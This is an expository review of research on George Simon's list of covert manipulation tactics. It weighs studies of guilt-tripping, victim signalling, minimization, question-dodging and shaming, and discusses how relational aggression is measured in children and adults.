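Simon's clients felt manipulated, but that doesn't show that anyone was trying to manipulate them. The American psychologist Marsha Linehan made this argument in her 1993 book on treating borderline personality disorder (BPD), a condition that involves intense emotions, unstable relationships and often self-harm. *Are People With BPD Manipulative?* (Phoenix_Rising, 2017) reproduces the relevant pages on a mental health forum.

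Linehan starts with dictionary definitions of manipulation as influencing people by devious or indirect means. She writes that her patients were usually direct and forceful when they wanted something. Their suicide threats and expressions of pain did affect other people, but if that were enough to count as manipulation, anyone in pain would be manipulating whoever came to help.

Linehan's main example is a person who threatens suicide whenever someone criticises them. If the critic always responds with reassurance, this rewards the threats and will probably make them more common. Linehan writes, "Function does not prove intention," and the person may not have intended this or even noticed the pattern.

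Her argument weakens one of Simon's better pieces of evidence, the girl who said she wished she had never been born, but only when she was in trouble or wanted something. The girl might have planned this timing, or she might have learned, without thinking about it, that the remarks made her mother relent.

Linehan goes further and says that only self-report can measure intent. To override someone's denial, we would have to treat them as a chronic liar or assume they had an unconscious intention, and she thinks clinicians' judgments are too unreliable to justify this in most cases.

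This is probably too strong. Suppose Leah texts a friend that she will mention her mother because Tom always gives in when she does. She has revealed her plan, whatever she later tells Tom. Her behaviour can also be evidence. If Tom's car breaks down during the conversation and Leah cheers up and asks someone else for a lift, she probably wanted the car. If she is still upset that evening, she probably meant what she said. But someone who knows only that Tom felt guilty has none of this evidence about Leah.

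NEABPD Israel's *On the Use of the Term Manipulation*, a page for relatives of people with borderline personality disorder, makes some weaker arguments for Linehan's conclusion. It cites the psychiatrist Blaise Aguirre, who said that his treatment programme stopped parents from visiting their children in hospital after a suicide attempt, and that the attempts ended after one or two times. (The page advises other families to visit anyway.) Aguirre concludes that the children had learned what worked and weren't trying to manipulate anyone. But even if his account is accurate, a child deliberately trying to get visits would also have stopped. The page also credits Linehan with the remark that people who keep ending up in hospital must be "very lousy manipulators" if they are trying to manipulate, but people often fail at what they are trying to do.

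Some people with the diagnosis accept the description. Phoenix_Rising rejects it, but was intrigued that several others in a forum discussion had called themselves manipulative. If self-report is the only measure of intent, as Linehan says, the reports of those who call themselves manipulative have to count too.

A frightened person and a calculating one can make the same remark, and Simon's list doesn't help a reader tell them apart, even if, as he could reply, he is mostly writing about people with little conscience.

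### When a denial counts as a tactic

Almost anything an innocent person says when accused of manipulation can be matched to a tactic on Simon's list. Suppose Tom has read Simon's book and tells Leah that she is guilt-tripping him. He can call her response denial if she says she isn't, feigning confusion if she asks what he means, rationalizing if she explains that she is worried about her mother, minimizing if she points out that it was only one remark, playing the victim if she says that the accusation hurts, and diversion if she gives up and talks about something else.

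Strictly speaking, Simon's definitions rule this out. Leah is feigning confusion only if she isn't confused, and she is in denial only if she did what Tom says she did. Tom needs to know whether she is guilty before he can use either label, so he can't use the label as evidence of her guilt, though he may easily do so in an argument.

The labels work better when a record shows what happened. If a husband denies moving the family's savings and the bank statement shows that he moved them, his denial is false, although he might have forgotten. A measure based on the list could require such evidence. It could also leave replies to accusations unscored, but that would exclude roughly half of Simon's tactics, which are ways of fending off a complaint.

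### "Manipulative" as a label for patients

Psychiatric staff have long called patients they find difficult "manipulative". In *Exploring Registered Psychiatric Nurses' Responses towards Service Users*, a nurse, Jane, said that people with borderline personality disorder were "manipulating you" and always seemed to exaggerate their feelings. Another, Helen, said that they usually took no responsibility and blamed other people or life events, which Simon might call playing the victim and projecting the blame. Both nurses were generalizing about everyone with the diagnosis, though they may have been right about particular patients.

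A case in Denman's *From behind the couch* (2009) shows how staff can come to think this way. Two days after leaving a psychiatric ward, Pamela was threatening to set fire to herself. She said she owed money to dealers and didn't feel safe in her flat. The crisis team thought she had been drinking and taking amphetamines and was a serious risk to herself and others, and she agreed to go into hospital. By the time she reached the ward, she had calmed down. A nurse who first met her there might have suspected her of staging the crisis to get a bed. But the drink and drugs may have been wearing off, and the dealers could no longer reach her.

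The philosopher Nancy Potter, in *What is manipulative behavior, anyway?* (2006), writes that clinicians use the word "manipulative" in widely varying ways, but clearly as a criticism. She adds that similar behaviour outside hospitals doesn't get the same name. For example, staff might call a patient manipulative for asking a second nurse for something the first had refused, but few people would say this of a customer who asked for the manager. Potter accepts that some patients do manipulate people, but she thinks that much of what staff call manipulation has other explanations, and that staff confuse whether behaviour is wrong with whether it is a symptom. She also cites studies in which carers had less empathy for patients because they saw them as manipulative, so a mistaken label harms patients.

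Len Bowers, a psychiatric nurse, was more interested in how staff could keep working with such patients. In *Manipulation* (2003), he reviewed three ways of understanding their behaviour: as normal, as the result of unconscious motives, and as the result of distorted thinking. He recommends these interpretations because they help staff respond without condemning the patient. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't establish which interpretation is true of a given patient. Simon told Frank that everyone is manipulative to some degree, so he would accept the normal-behaviour interpretation up to a point, but he would reject unconscious motives for most of the people he writes about.

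Bowers also had a very broad concept of manipulation. According to *Dangerous and Severe Personality Disorder*, Metapsychology's review of his book, his concept ranges from consciously pursuing clear goals to emotional, unconscious behaviour with obscure goals, and includes corrupting and bullying people. Ward staff may need to deal with all of these, but two nurses who call a patient manipulative could mean quite different things.

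### Could the list be useful anyway?

Simon's defenders can reply that a client needs only a name for what keeps happening to her, not a scientific measure. Simon told Frank that his book was still a bestseller after twenty-two years, and he took this as a sign that it describes the problem well.

The sales show that many readers find the list convincing, but recognition alone is weak evidence that the list is valid. Most readers have at some point seen a partner or parent make an excuse, sulk or change the subject. Many people also recognise themselves in horoscopes, which are vague enough to fit almost anyone, though Simon's examples are more specific.

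The reply is strongest when the client describes her own experience. If Mary learns to say, "I feel guilty and I haven't changed my mind," she can hold her ground whether or not Joe is manipulating her, and no rater study could show that she was wrong about how she felt. But "Joe is guilt-tripping me" is a claim about Joe. Mary might leave him because of it, or stop listening when he has a fair complaint, so it matters whether she is right.

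It also matters whether reading the list makes Mary better at telling manipulative remarks from honest ones. Suppose that before reading it she notices 40% of manipulative remarks and wrongly suspects 10% of honest ones, and that afterwards she notices 80% but wrongly suspects 50%. She would feel much more alert and catch Joe twice as often, but she would be slightly worse at telling the two kinds of remark apart. Her d′, a standard measure that compares the two rates, would fall from about 1.03 to 0.84.

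Researchers could test this directly by giving half of a group of volunteers Simon's list and the other half a general article about relationships. Both halves would then judge recorded conversations in which the researchers had told some of the speakers to manipulate their partners. To find out whether the list helps people in their own lives, the researchers would need to follow the volunteers for some months and also question the people they live with.

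## What do studies of single tactics show?

Researchers have studied several of the tactics one at a time, mostly without Simon's list in mind. They have done a lot of work on guilt-tripping and excuses, and less on playing the victim, dodging questions and ridicule. Showing that people use these tactics is fairly easy. Showing that a tactic changes what someone else does is harder, and telling it apart from an honest complaint or a sincere excuse is harder still.

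### Guilt-tripping between adults

In 1991, Anita Vangelisti, John Daly and Janine Rudnick published four studies of guilt in conversation. In the first, they sorted the ways people make each other feel guilty into twelve techniques. The most common were reminding the other person of what they owe the relationship, listing one's own sacrifices, reminding them of the duties of their role, comparing them with someone else, and questioning them. If Leah still wants Tom's car, she could mention that she drove him to the airport in March, or that Ben always lends her his car.

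People used guilt mainly to persuade others, so Simon is probably right that a guilt trip usually has a goal. But persuading someone needn't mean fighting them. Leah might use the same techniques to get Tom to visit his own mother.

The second study found that people are more likely to use guilt in closer relationships, and that they think others use it more than they do. The average person can't use guilt less than average, so some of these judgments must be wrong. People may overlook their own guilt trips, or see guilt trips in other people's remarks when there are none, but this finding alone doesn't show which.

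In the last two studies, Vangelisti and her colleagues analysed how the twelve guilt techniques related to one another and found that they might reduce to six clusters. They then wrote a short questionnaire about how much people use guilt, how easily they do it and how susceptible they are to it. The scores correlated with several personality measures related to communication, but this doesn't show that high scorers guilt-trip people more often. Nobody seems to have done the same work for Simon's whole list.

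A much smaller study suggests why people might underestimate their own use of guilt. Humeny's *A Qualitative Investigation of a Guilt Trip* describes interviews with three men and three women in Ontario, aged 21 to 32, who had all been on both sides of a guilt trip. One man, Will, thought that guilt trips "must be planned in advance". But when he described guilt-tripping someone himself, he said he hadn't deliberately tried to make her feel bad and that it was probably more subconscious, so by his own definition it wasn't a guilt trip.

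Humeny divides the guilt trips into three types:

- Some were half a joke. One woman never charged her phone on work trips, and her boyfriend made exaggerated complaints about it. She found this annoying, but both of them knew what he was doing.
- Some were a kind of moral education. Luke's father told him how his behaviour affected other people, and Luke felt guilty and changed it. Luke wasn't sure that this was a guilt trip at all.
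- Some came out of distress. JJ's girlfriend would cry on the phone while he was at work to get him to come home. JJ doubted that she thought about what she was doing, but said "she just knew how to get what she wanted".

The third type, which Humeny calls a side effect, is closest to what Simon describes, and by JJ's account is the least deliberate. The joking type was the most strategic and did the least harm. This fits poorly with Simon's view that deliberateness is part of what makes a tactic aggressive, but six interviews can't settle the matter, and only JJ described the third type. All six people knew one of the interviewers, nobody interviewed the other person in each story, and one researcher did all the coding. The study shows that guilt trips vary, but not how common each type is.

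Other researchers have also thought that some guilt trips are for the target's own good. In *How to make someone feel guilty*, a conceptual analysis, Miceli (1992) argues that making people feel guilty helps them learn social norms and is also an effective way to exercise power over them. Luke's father may well have been doing both.

In a 1995 article, Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton studied stories people wrote about guilt in their own lives. Guilt mostly came up in close relationships, and people who had felt guilty about hurting someone were more likely to say they had apologised or learned a lesson. The stories about making someone else feel guilty often began with a complaint of neglect. Some people who had made others feel guilty later felt guilty about doing so, which the researchers called "metaguilt", and some of those made to feel guilty resented it. The stories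 are memories people chose to write down, so they may be tidier than the events were.

### Guilt in couples' arguments

Researchers have also studied guilt-tripping as it happens. The psychologist Nickola Overall and her colleagues (2014) followed couples from day to day in one study, and in another had observers rate couples discussing a conflict. They focused on people with high attachment anxiety, who worry a lot that their partners will leave or don't love them enough.

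Anxious people felt more hurt by criticism and conflict. They showed their hurt in exaggerated ways, and observers saw more guilt-inducing behaviour from them, which made their partners feel guiltier. When their partners felt guilty, anxious people stayed more confident that their partners were committed and felt better about the relationship, but the partners became less satisfied. For people low in anxiety, greater guilt in a partner had harmful effects.

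Simon asks whether such behaviour is an attack or a defence, and here it seems to have been both. The anxious partner was frightened and really was hurt, but showing that hurt also put pressure on the other person. An observer might have called it covert aggression or a cry for help, depending on whether they could see only the pressure or only the fear.

*Attachment insecurity and inducing guilt to produce desired change in romantic partners* brings together three studies of couples and finds that guilt worked less well on people high in attachment avoidance, who dislike depending on others. They were less motivated to change, and when their partner tried guilt on them during an argument, the couple resolved less of the problem. Simon says that guilt works best on conscientious people. These studies support the general idea that how well guilt works depends on the target, but avoidance is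 a different trait from lack of conscience, and a conscientious person high in avoidance might still resist guilt.

The effect can also be very brief. For the thesis *The link between depressive symptoms and guilt induction*, observers coded the behaviour of 152 couples. When one partner induced guilt, the other at first became more accommodating, for example by smiling or offering encouragement, but was relatively less accommodating thirty seconds later. Someone who induces guilt may therefore get an immediate reward and not connect the tactic with the less accommodating behaviour that follows, which is one way a person could fall into the habit without planning to.

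The thesis also includes a survey of 217 people, in which those who experienced more guilt induction were more tolerant of one of four forms of partner violence. This is a serious harm if the finding is right, but four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Someone should repeat the survey before anyone relies on it.

### Does more guilt mean more compliance?

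Researchers who study charity appeals and public campaigns have tested guilt in experiments, which make it easier to tell cause from effect. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) is a meta-analysis of 26 effects. In it, stronger appeals made people feel guiltier, with a correlation of 0.29, and angrier, at 0.24. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) But the amount of guilt an appeal produced didn't predict how much it changed people's attitudes or intentions.

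A later meta-analysis by Wei Peng and colleagues found that guilt had a small persuasive effect. According to Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, guilt worked better when it appealed to people's general wish to improve society than when it held them responsible for a particular problem. Scientific American covered the same analysis under a headline that sounds quite different, *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result*.

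A guilt trip from a husband or friend is harder to ignore than a stranger's leaflet asking for money, since Mary has to have dinner with Joe. Still, the guilt trips on Simon's list mostly accuse the target of being selfish or uncaring, and this kind seems to persuade least in public appeals. In private it may get results mainly because the target wants the argument to stop.

### When parents use guilt

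Developmental psychologists usually treat parental guilt-tripping as part of psychological control, meaning attempts to control a child through the child's thoughts and feelings. In an influential 1996 article, Brian Barber distinguished psychological control from behavioural control, such as setting a curfew or asking where a child is going. He found that adolescents who reported more psychological control also tended to report more depression.

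Barber's work is good evidence that a group of these behaviours goes with unhappiness, but weaker evidence about guilt-tripping in particular. His concept also covers withdrawing affection, attacking a child's character and dismissing their feelings. The short questionnaire based on his work includes an item on whether a parent changes the subject when the child has something to say. A depressed teenager's high total score may therefore have little to do with guilt-tripping.

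Wong and Rote (2025), in *How parents leverage guilt and pride*, separated guilt from other tactics and asked what the guilt was about. They surveyed 142 young people in the United States and 124 in Hong Kong about how their parents had treated them while they were growing up. The questions covered four kinds of issue: moral (affecting other people), conventional (social rules), prudential (such as the child's health and safety) and personal (such as friends, clothes and free time).

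In both places, young people whose parents made them feel guilty about personal issues reported worse relationships with their parents. Guilt about the other three kinds of issue was associated with worse relationships only in the American sample. Wong and Rote also cite earlier studies in which adolescents found guilt and shame more acceptable, and less controlling, when they had hurt someone or done something dangerous. So a mother who says "Think how your brother felt" may be doing something quite different from one who says "You'd break my heart if you wore that," although both induce guilt.

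The study has two main limits. Young people who already get on badly with their parents may remember more guilt, and the small samples could partly explain why one result appears in 142 Americans but not in 124 people from Hong Kong.

*From parental psychological control to hidden emotional pressure*, a 2026 review, suggests how guilt might do harm. If parents repeatedly say that a child's disagreement or independence makes them sad, the child may come to feel responsible for keeping them happy, and may hide anger or sadness to do so. This would help explain why guilt over personal choices is the most damaging, since a child makes such choices every day. But studies that question young people only once can't show whether this process happens.

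### Playing the victim

Simon's tactic of playing the victim involves some pretence, but the best-known recent questionnaire on the subject measures a sincere feeling. In *The Tendency for Interpersonal Victimhood*, Gabay, Hameiri and colleagues (2020) define this tendency as a lasting feeling of being a victim across many kinds of relationship. They wrote 29 statements based on interviews in which 20 people described being hurt. They gave these to 249 Jewish Israelis, dropped seven statements that didn't fit, and tested the remaining 22 on another 610.

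The statements fell into four groups. People with a strong tendency toward victimhood want others to recognise their suffering, see themselves as morally better than those who hurt them, have less empathy for others, and dwell on what happened. A model with these four dimensions and one overall tendency fitted the answers far better than a single-factor model, but only slightly better than a model with the four dimensions alone. The evidence for four dimensions is therefore stronger than the evidence for a single overall tendency.

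In later studies, Gabay and colleagues found that people who scored higher were more inclined to see bad intentions in others and to want revenge. These people need not be lying or have suffered serious trauma. Some may accuse others of selfishness to control them, but Gabay and colleagues also suggest that seeing oneself as morally superior could be a defence against painful feelings.

The tendency was higher in people with anxious attachment, as guilt induction was in the studies of couples. In *Unraveling the Mindset of Victimhood*, Kaufman quotes the researchers' explanation that victimhood gives anxious people a way to get attention and compassion while also expressing their bad feelings. Amanda, in Simon's example, could fit this description without pretending anything.

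Ekin Ok and colleagues (2021) studied "virtuous victim signalling", in which someone publicly presents themselves as both disadvantaged and morally good. In one experiment, they varied whether a person in a story was a victim, for example of a shooting, and whether the person was at a school or a strip club. Readers were most willing to help a victim who also seemed virtuous.

Ok and colleagues also found that people who reported more of this signalling scored higher on narcissism and Machiavellianism, and were more likely to cheat. In *Virtuous victimhood as a Dark Triad resource transfer strategy*, Bates, Grant and colleagues (2025) repeated the main personality study, which had 300 American participants. They recruited 750 British adults, published their plan in advance, and again found that both traits predicted signalling.

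A second study of 750 people found even stronger results. With other traits held equal, someone one standard deviation higher in narcissism scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on virtuous victimhood, and the figure for Machiavellianism was 0.22. But here Bates and colleagues replaced the questions about signalling with the questionnaire by Gabay and colleagues, which asks how people feel rather than what they signal to others. This makes the result hard to count as evidence of a deliberate strategy. Narcissistic people may sincerely feel mistreated because they expect so much from others.

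The questionnaires also overlap. The narcissism scale includes the statement "I am the most caring person in my social surrounding," and one part of the victimhood scale measures belief in one's own moral superiority. Someone who thinks very highly of their own kindness will tend to score high on both, which may partly explain why the correlation was larger in the second study.

People answering the signalling questionnaire report how often they have told others that outside circumstances prevent them from pursuing their goals. A disabled person who can't get into a building would be telling the truth if they said this. Ok and colleagues controlled for disability, income, ethnicity and a tendency to fantasise, so real disadvantage probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But an average correlation with personality is very little help in judging whether a particular person's complaint is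 honest.

There is better evidence that people benefit from being seen as victims. Bates and colleagues cite 17 studies by Jillian Jordan and Maryam Kouchaki in which people judged victims to be more moral than non-victims, even without other evidence of their morality. They also cite Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner's finding that people blame wrongdoers less when they see them as victims. Someone who convincingly pretended to be a victim would presumably get the same benefits.

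The pretence can fail, though. *The honesty behind tears*, a 2025 study, asked observers to judge people with and without tears in different situations. Tears raised ratings of manipulativeness from 3.99 to 4.44 in situations that suggested manipulation, but only from 3.40 to 3.58 in others. Crying therefore seems to make an already suspicious audience more suspicious, although the observers were judging strangers, and a parent or partner might react quite differently.

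### Minimization and excuses

Offenders do minimize what they have done. In 2005, Kris Henning and colleagues published a study of 1,267 men and 159 women convicted of violence against a partner. Many denied the incident or played down how serious it was, and both men and women tended to blame their partners more than themselves. Some may have been right to blame their partners, such as a woman convicted after hitting back at a violent husband. But so many denied or played down the violence that it would be surprising if they were all telling the truth.

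The setting probably made this worse, because offenders undergoing an official assessment have a strong incentive to present themselves well. Many did describe themselves in unrealistically favourable terms. The study shows what people say to an assessor after a conviction, and Joe might talk to Mary quite differently.

The psychologists Alvaro Barriga and John Gibbs introduced the How I Think questionnaire in 1996 to measure a related way of thinking. It asks young people how much they agree with statements that excuse antisocial behaviour. These fall into four categories: self-centred thinking, blaming others, assuming the worst, and "minimizing/mislabeling", such as the idea that everybody breaks the law and it's no big deal. Young offenders scored higher than other young people, and people with higher scores reported more antisocial behaviour.

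This is more validation than Simon's version of minimization has had. But a teenager could agree that lawbreaking is no big deal without ever using that attitude as a tactic on anyone. The four categories also tend to correlate strongly, so a high score may reflect a general readiness to excuse bad behaviour more than a habit of minimizing.

Shadd Maruna and Ruth Mann (2006) argue that much of this research misreads excuses. Nearly everyone makes excuses after doing something wrong. Psychologists treat this as normal or even healthy in most people, but when an offender does it, they call it a cognitive distortion and suspect it caused the crime. Maruna and Mann point out that an excuse given afterwards is poor evidence of what the person was thinking beforehand. They also note that an offender can look bad whichever explanation he gives. If he blames circumstances, he seems to be thinking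 like a criminal, and if he says "I did it because that's the kind of person I am", he seems to be admitting that he is one.

The second answer could well be the worse sign. A man who thinks he hit someone because he was drunk can give up drinking, but if he thinks he is simply violent, he has less reason to try to change. A large meta-analysis by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon (2005) gives Maruna and Mann some support. It found that denial and minimization had little or no relationship with reoffending among sexual offenders.

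Minimization can still harm the person hearing it. If Joe tells Mary that he barely raised his voice, she may start to doubt her memory, even if his excuse doesn't help predict what he will do next week. Maruna and Mann's argument is about what excuses reveal about the speaker, and Simon's is partly about their effect on the listener, so both could be right.

In one of several studies published in 1987, Bernard Weiner and colleagues made one participant late to meet another and told some of the latecomers to give a good excuse, some a bad one and some none. The people who had been waiting were less angry if they heard a good excuse. But they had waited only a few minutes for a stranger, and an excuse may not reduce anger as much in someone whose partner has hurt them.

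### Dodging a question

Todd Rogers and Michael Norton (2011) tested diversion directly. Participants heard a speaker give a fluent answer about health care. Some heard it after a question about health care, while others heard the same answer after a question about illegal drug use, a fairly similar topic, or terrorism, a dissimilar one.

Listeners often missed the dodge when the question was about drugs, and they didn't rate the speaker any worse for it. They were much more likely to notice when the question was about terrorism. In another of the four experiments, listeners preferred a speaker who fluently answered a similar question to one who answered the question asked but stumbled.

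Rogers and Norton think that listeners usually attend to whether they like the speaker and don't check each answer for relevance. Two further results support this. Listeners caught more dodges when told to judge whether the answers were relevant, and when the question stayed on the screen during the answer.

This fits Simon's story about Al and Don well. Al's talk about Don's sales was close enough to Don's question about being replaced to feel like an answer. Changing to an unrelated subject, such as football, would probably not have worked. The listeners also didn't need to be especially conscientious to miss the dodge.

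The participants had less at stake than Don, though, because they were listening to a stranger answer someone else's question. A person worried about losing his job might remember exactly what he had asked, or he might be so relieved by a friendly tone that he stopped listening. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

People also have good reasons to dodge. Bradford Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer (2020) found that people who answered an unwelcome question with a question of their own generally made a better impression than people who refused to answer. For example, a job applicant who is asked whether she plans to have children can ask the interviewer whether he has any. She is hiding something and steering the conversation, which is diversion by Simon's definition, but the interviewer is the one who has done something wrong.

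### Shaming

Shaming is difficult to study separately because researchers often count it as something else. Vangelisti and her colleagues include comparing the target with another person among their twelve guilt techniques, but Simon called it shaming when Joe compared Mary with "any good parent". One of the guilt trips in Humeny's interviews suggested that the target would be a bad person unless she changed, which was closer to shaming because it was about her character.

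Shaming may be the more harmful of the two. Wong and Rote write that studies have generally linked parents' use of shame and embarrassment with poorer adjustment in children, but have sometimes linked guilt with good adjustment. A child who feels guilty about breaking a window can apologise and help pay for it, while it's less obvious what a child can do about being a disappointment. But parents who shame their children may also treat them badly in other ways, so shaming might not be the main cause of the poorer adjustment.

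An experiment by Leslie Janes and James Olson (2000) shows more clearly how ridicule affects people who witness it. Each participant watched a recording of a person making fun of someone else, of themselves, or of nobody. Those who had watched someone else being ridiculed conformed more to other people's supposed opinions afterwards and were more afraid of failing. A sarcastic remark to one child at dinner may therefore also keep the others in line. The experiment doesn't show how the target reacts, and some targets might well get angry and refuse to cooperate.

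### Sorting the evidence

| Tactic | Do people do it? | Does it influence others? | Can researchers tell it from ordinary or honest behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-tripping | Yes, in surveys and observed arguments | Yes, but often briefly, and it can cause anger | Not reliably, because the hurt may be real |
| Playing the victim | People do present themselves as victims, but few studies check whether they are pretending | Yes, people help and excuse those they see as victims | No |
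| Minimization | Yes, among convicted offenders | Good excuses reduce anger, with less evidence on minimization itself | Only where there is a record of what happened |
| Diversion and evasion | Yes | Yes, listeners miss dodges to similar questions | They can identify a non-answer, but not the reason for it |
| Shaming | Yes, though often counted as guilt | Ridicule makes onlookers conform more | No |

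Most of these behaviours do affect people in roughly the way Simon says, so the evidence for the middle column is stronger than critics of the clinical lists might expect. His account has least support in the last column, because that column depends on what the speaker believes and wants, and most of the studies either don't measure this or rely on the speaker to report it.

Diversion has the best evidence of these tactics because researchers can compare the answer with the question without knowing anything about the speaker. In the same way, a transcript of Al's conversation with Don could show that Al never said whether he planned to replace Don. Researchers would still have to find out whether Al was deceiving Don or hadn't decided.

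## How is relational aggression measured, and is it distinct from open aggression?

Researchers usually measure relational aggression by asking children which of their classmates gossip, leave people out or threaten to end friendships. The answers suggest that relational aggression is distinct from open aggression, such as hitting and shouting, although many children engage in both kinds. The correlation between the two varies widely across studies, and much of the variation seems to come from who answered the questions and how the researchers worded them.

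### The early studies

In an experiment published in 1969, the psychologist Norma Feshbach put six- and seven-year-olds into clubs of two and then introduced a newcomer. In the first few minutes, girls were more likely than boys to ignore or exclude the newcomer, which Feshbach called indirect aggression. She had the advantage of watching the behaviour herself, but she couldn't tell whether a child who ignored the newcomer was being aggressive or was just shy.

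Kirsti Lagerspetz, Kaj Björkqvist and Tarja Peltonen (1988) asked 167 Finnish children aged 11 and 12 what each of their classmates did when angry. Some children hit or shouted, while others, more often girls, gossiped or made a new friend as revenge. Girls also had tighter friendship groups, which the researchers thought gave them more opportunity to hurt each other through friends.

Crick and Grotpeter's 1995 study of American children gave the field its standard method, peer nomination. Each child got a class list and named up to three classmates who fit each description. The descriptions of overt aggression covered hitting, starting fights and calling people mean names. The descriptions of relational aggression included leaving someone out to get back at them, and telling friends that you'll stop liking them unless they do what you say. Factor analysis separated the two kinds of aggression,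 but scores for the two correlated at 0.54.

Crick and Grotpeter then counted a child as aggressive if their score was more than one standard deviation above the average. By this standard, 17.4% of girls and 2.0% of boys were high in relational aggression alone, and another 3.8% of girls and 9.4% of boys were high in both kinds. In total, 21.2% of girls and 11.4% of boys were high in relational aggression. That is a ratio of less than two to one, compared with more than eight to one when children high in both kinds are left out.

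Britt Galen and Marion Underwood (1997) counted disdainful looks as social aggression, along with gossip and the manipulation of friendships. When they asked children and teenagers how hurtful different acts were, only the boys said that physical aggression hurt more than social aggression. In a second study, they had a child provoke girls in a laboratory while observers coded the girls' behavior. A questionnaire would probably miss much of this behavior, since few people remember how often they roll their eyes.

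### How nominations become a score

Suppose a researcher asks a class of six pupils two questions about relational aggression, such as who spreads rumours and who leaves people out, and two about overt aggression. She then counts how many times classmates name each pupil.

| Pupil | Relational nominations | Relational score | Overt nominations | Overt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.5 |
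| Bo | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Carys | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dev | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ella | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Finn | 0 | −1.0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The class average is 2 nominations for each kind of aggression, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the counts are, is also 2. To get Ana's relational score, the researcher subtracts the average from her 6 nominations and divides by the standard deviation: (6 − 2) ÷ 2 = 2.0. This score, called a z-score, means Ana is two standard deviations above the class average, which has a score of 0.

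Researchers convert nominations to z-scores within each class to combine classes of different sizes, since six nominations mean more in a class of 12 than in a class of 30. But a z-score compares a pupil only with their own classmates. In a class where everyone gossips constantly, a pupil could get six nominations and still score below zero. The average is also zero by definition in every class and every year, so these scores can't show whether teenagers in general become more relationally aggressive as they get older.

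Nominations have an advantage over self-report because Ana may not admit to spreading rumours, or may not think of what she does as spreading rumours. They also combine the views of people who see her every day. But if Finn can't stand Bo, he may name Bo for things he hasn't seen him do, so Bo can look relationally aggressive because he is disliked.

Nominations also miss aggression that stays hidden. Malamut, Luo and Schwartz (2020), in *Prospective Associations between Popularity, Victimization, and Aggression in Early Adolescence*, point out that people who spread rumours can easily conceal their identity. If Ella starts a rumour and nobody finds out, she gets no nominations for it, while Ana gets several because her peers found out that she had started one. This is a serious gap because people often use nominations as evidence about covert behaviour.

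### One form of aggression or several?

Archer and Coyne's review concluded that indirect, relational and social aggression are essentially one thing, but researchers who cite it still disagree over what to call it. Krahé and Busching (2014), in *Interplay of normative beliefs and behavior in developmental patterns*, quote its conclusion but choose "relational" because all three share harm to relationships. Malamut, Luo and Schwartz choose "indirect" and say they are following the review's recommendation.

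Their results give some support to both sides of the older debate. They asked American high-school pupils which of their peers gossiped and which were mean to people by ignoring or excluding them. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.75, so on the aggressor's side gossip and exclusion look like one kind of behaviour. On the victim's side the two differed, with popular pupils slightly more likely than others to have mean things said about them (a correlation of 0.10) but much less likely to be left out (−0.34). A researcher who combined the two measures would mostly miss the popular victims.

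The silent treatment may also not belong with the other forms of relational aggression. In *Emotional pathways to aggression*, McVay, Santo and colleagues (2026) asked 109 Canadian pupils in the fifth and sixth grades to name classmates of their own sex who fitted three descriptions of relational aggression. Nominations for excluding people and for talking behind their backs correlated at 0.70. But nominations for ignoring someone when angry correlated with these at only 0.28 and 0.35, and more strongly, at 0.48, with being easily annoyed.

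A girl who stops talking to a friend after a quarrel may only want to be left alone. Excluding someone from a game or spreading a rumour needs other people's cooperation, so it is harder to do by accident. The sample is small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but researchers who include the silent treatment in their measures may be measuring hurt feelings as well as aggression.

### Questionnaires for adults

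Adults don't have classmates to report on them, so researchers mostly ask people about themselves. Björkqvist, Karin Österman and Lagerspetz (1994) used the phrase "covert aggression" in a study of Finnish university employees and distinguished two forms. Rational-appearing aggression, which was more typical of men, included interrupting people and criticising their work unfairly while seeming to be objective. Social manipulation, which was more typical of women, included gossip and insulting remarks about someone's private life.

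Björkqvist and his colleagues explained both with what they called the effect/danger ratio, the idea that people choose whatever does the most harm at the least risk to themselves. Simon could agree with this, and some of his examples resemble rational-appearing aggression. Joe, for instance, could have said that he was only being careful when he wondered aloud about a doctor's credentials.

The two traditions overlap most in the Indirect Aggression Scale, which Sarah Forrest, Virginia Eatough and Mark Shevlin published in 2005. Its three parts are social exclusion, malicious humour and guilt induction. The guilt items cover emotional blackmail, pretending to be hurt to make someone feel bad, and using a relationship to get someone to change a decision. Malicious humour includes sarcasm, which Simon would call shaming.

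The measure has one version for aggressors and another for targets. This matters a good deal for the guilt items, because only the aggressor knows whether they were pretending to be hurt. Researchers could measure how often targets and aggressors agree by giving the two versions to both members of many pairs of friends.

Chatelois and colleagues gave a different questionnaire to 571 people aged 17 to 22 in Quebec, more than half of whom had had conduct problems as children. Its five items on proactive relational aggression and six on reactive relational aggression were not very reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related items, was 0.54 for the proactive items and 0.63 for the reactive ones, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

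The way they collected answers may have been part of the problem. Research assistants read the questions aloud and wrote down the responses, and few people admitted to proactive aggression. It is probably hard to tell a stranger that you go cold on your friends until you get your way. One reactive item also asks whether people get upset or angry when a friend wants to get close to someone else. That describes jealousy, which people can feel without acting aggressively.

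Chatelois and colleagues handled the low reliability with a statistical model that separates what the items share from the noise in each one. The model supported the distinction between proactive and reactive aggression. People with more hostile attitudes towards women reported more of both kinds, and the link with reactive aggression was stronger in men. Attitudes and aggression were measured at the same time, so the study can't show that the attitudes cause the aggression.

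### How closely do relational and open aggression go together?

In 2008, Noel Card, Brian Stucky, Gita Sawalani and Todd Little published a meta-analysis of 148 studies with almost 74,000 children and adolescents. The average correlation between direct and indirect aggression was 0.76, which is high enough to raise the question of whether researchers have been measuring one thing.

The correlation between relational and open aggression varies widely across individual studies. *Forms of aggression, peer relationships, and relational victimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used five questions about each kind of aggression in a study of 686 Chinese adolescents, and found correlations of 0.65 in one sex and 0.73 in the other. *Bidirectional Associations between Popularity, Popularity Goal, and Aggression* (Malamut, van den Berg and colleagues, 2020) asked Dutch pupils only one question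 about each kind, and found correlations from 0.33 to 0.56, which were higher for boys than for girls in every grade.

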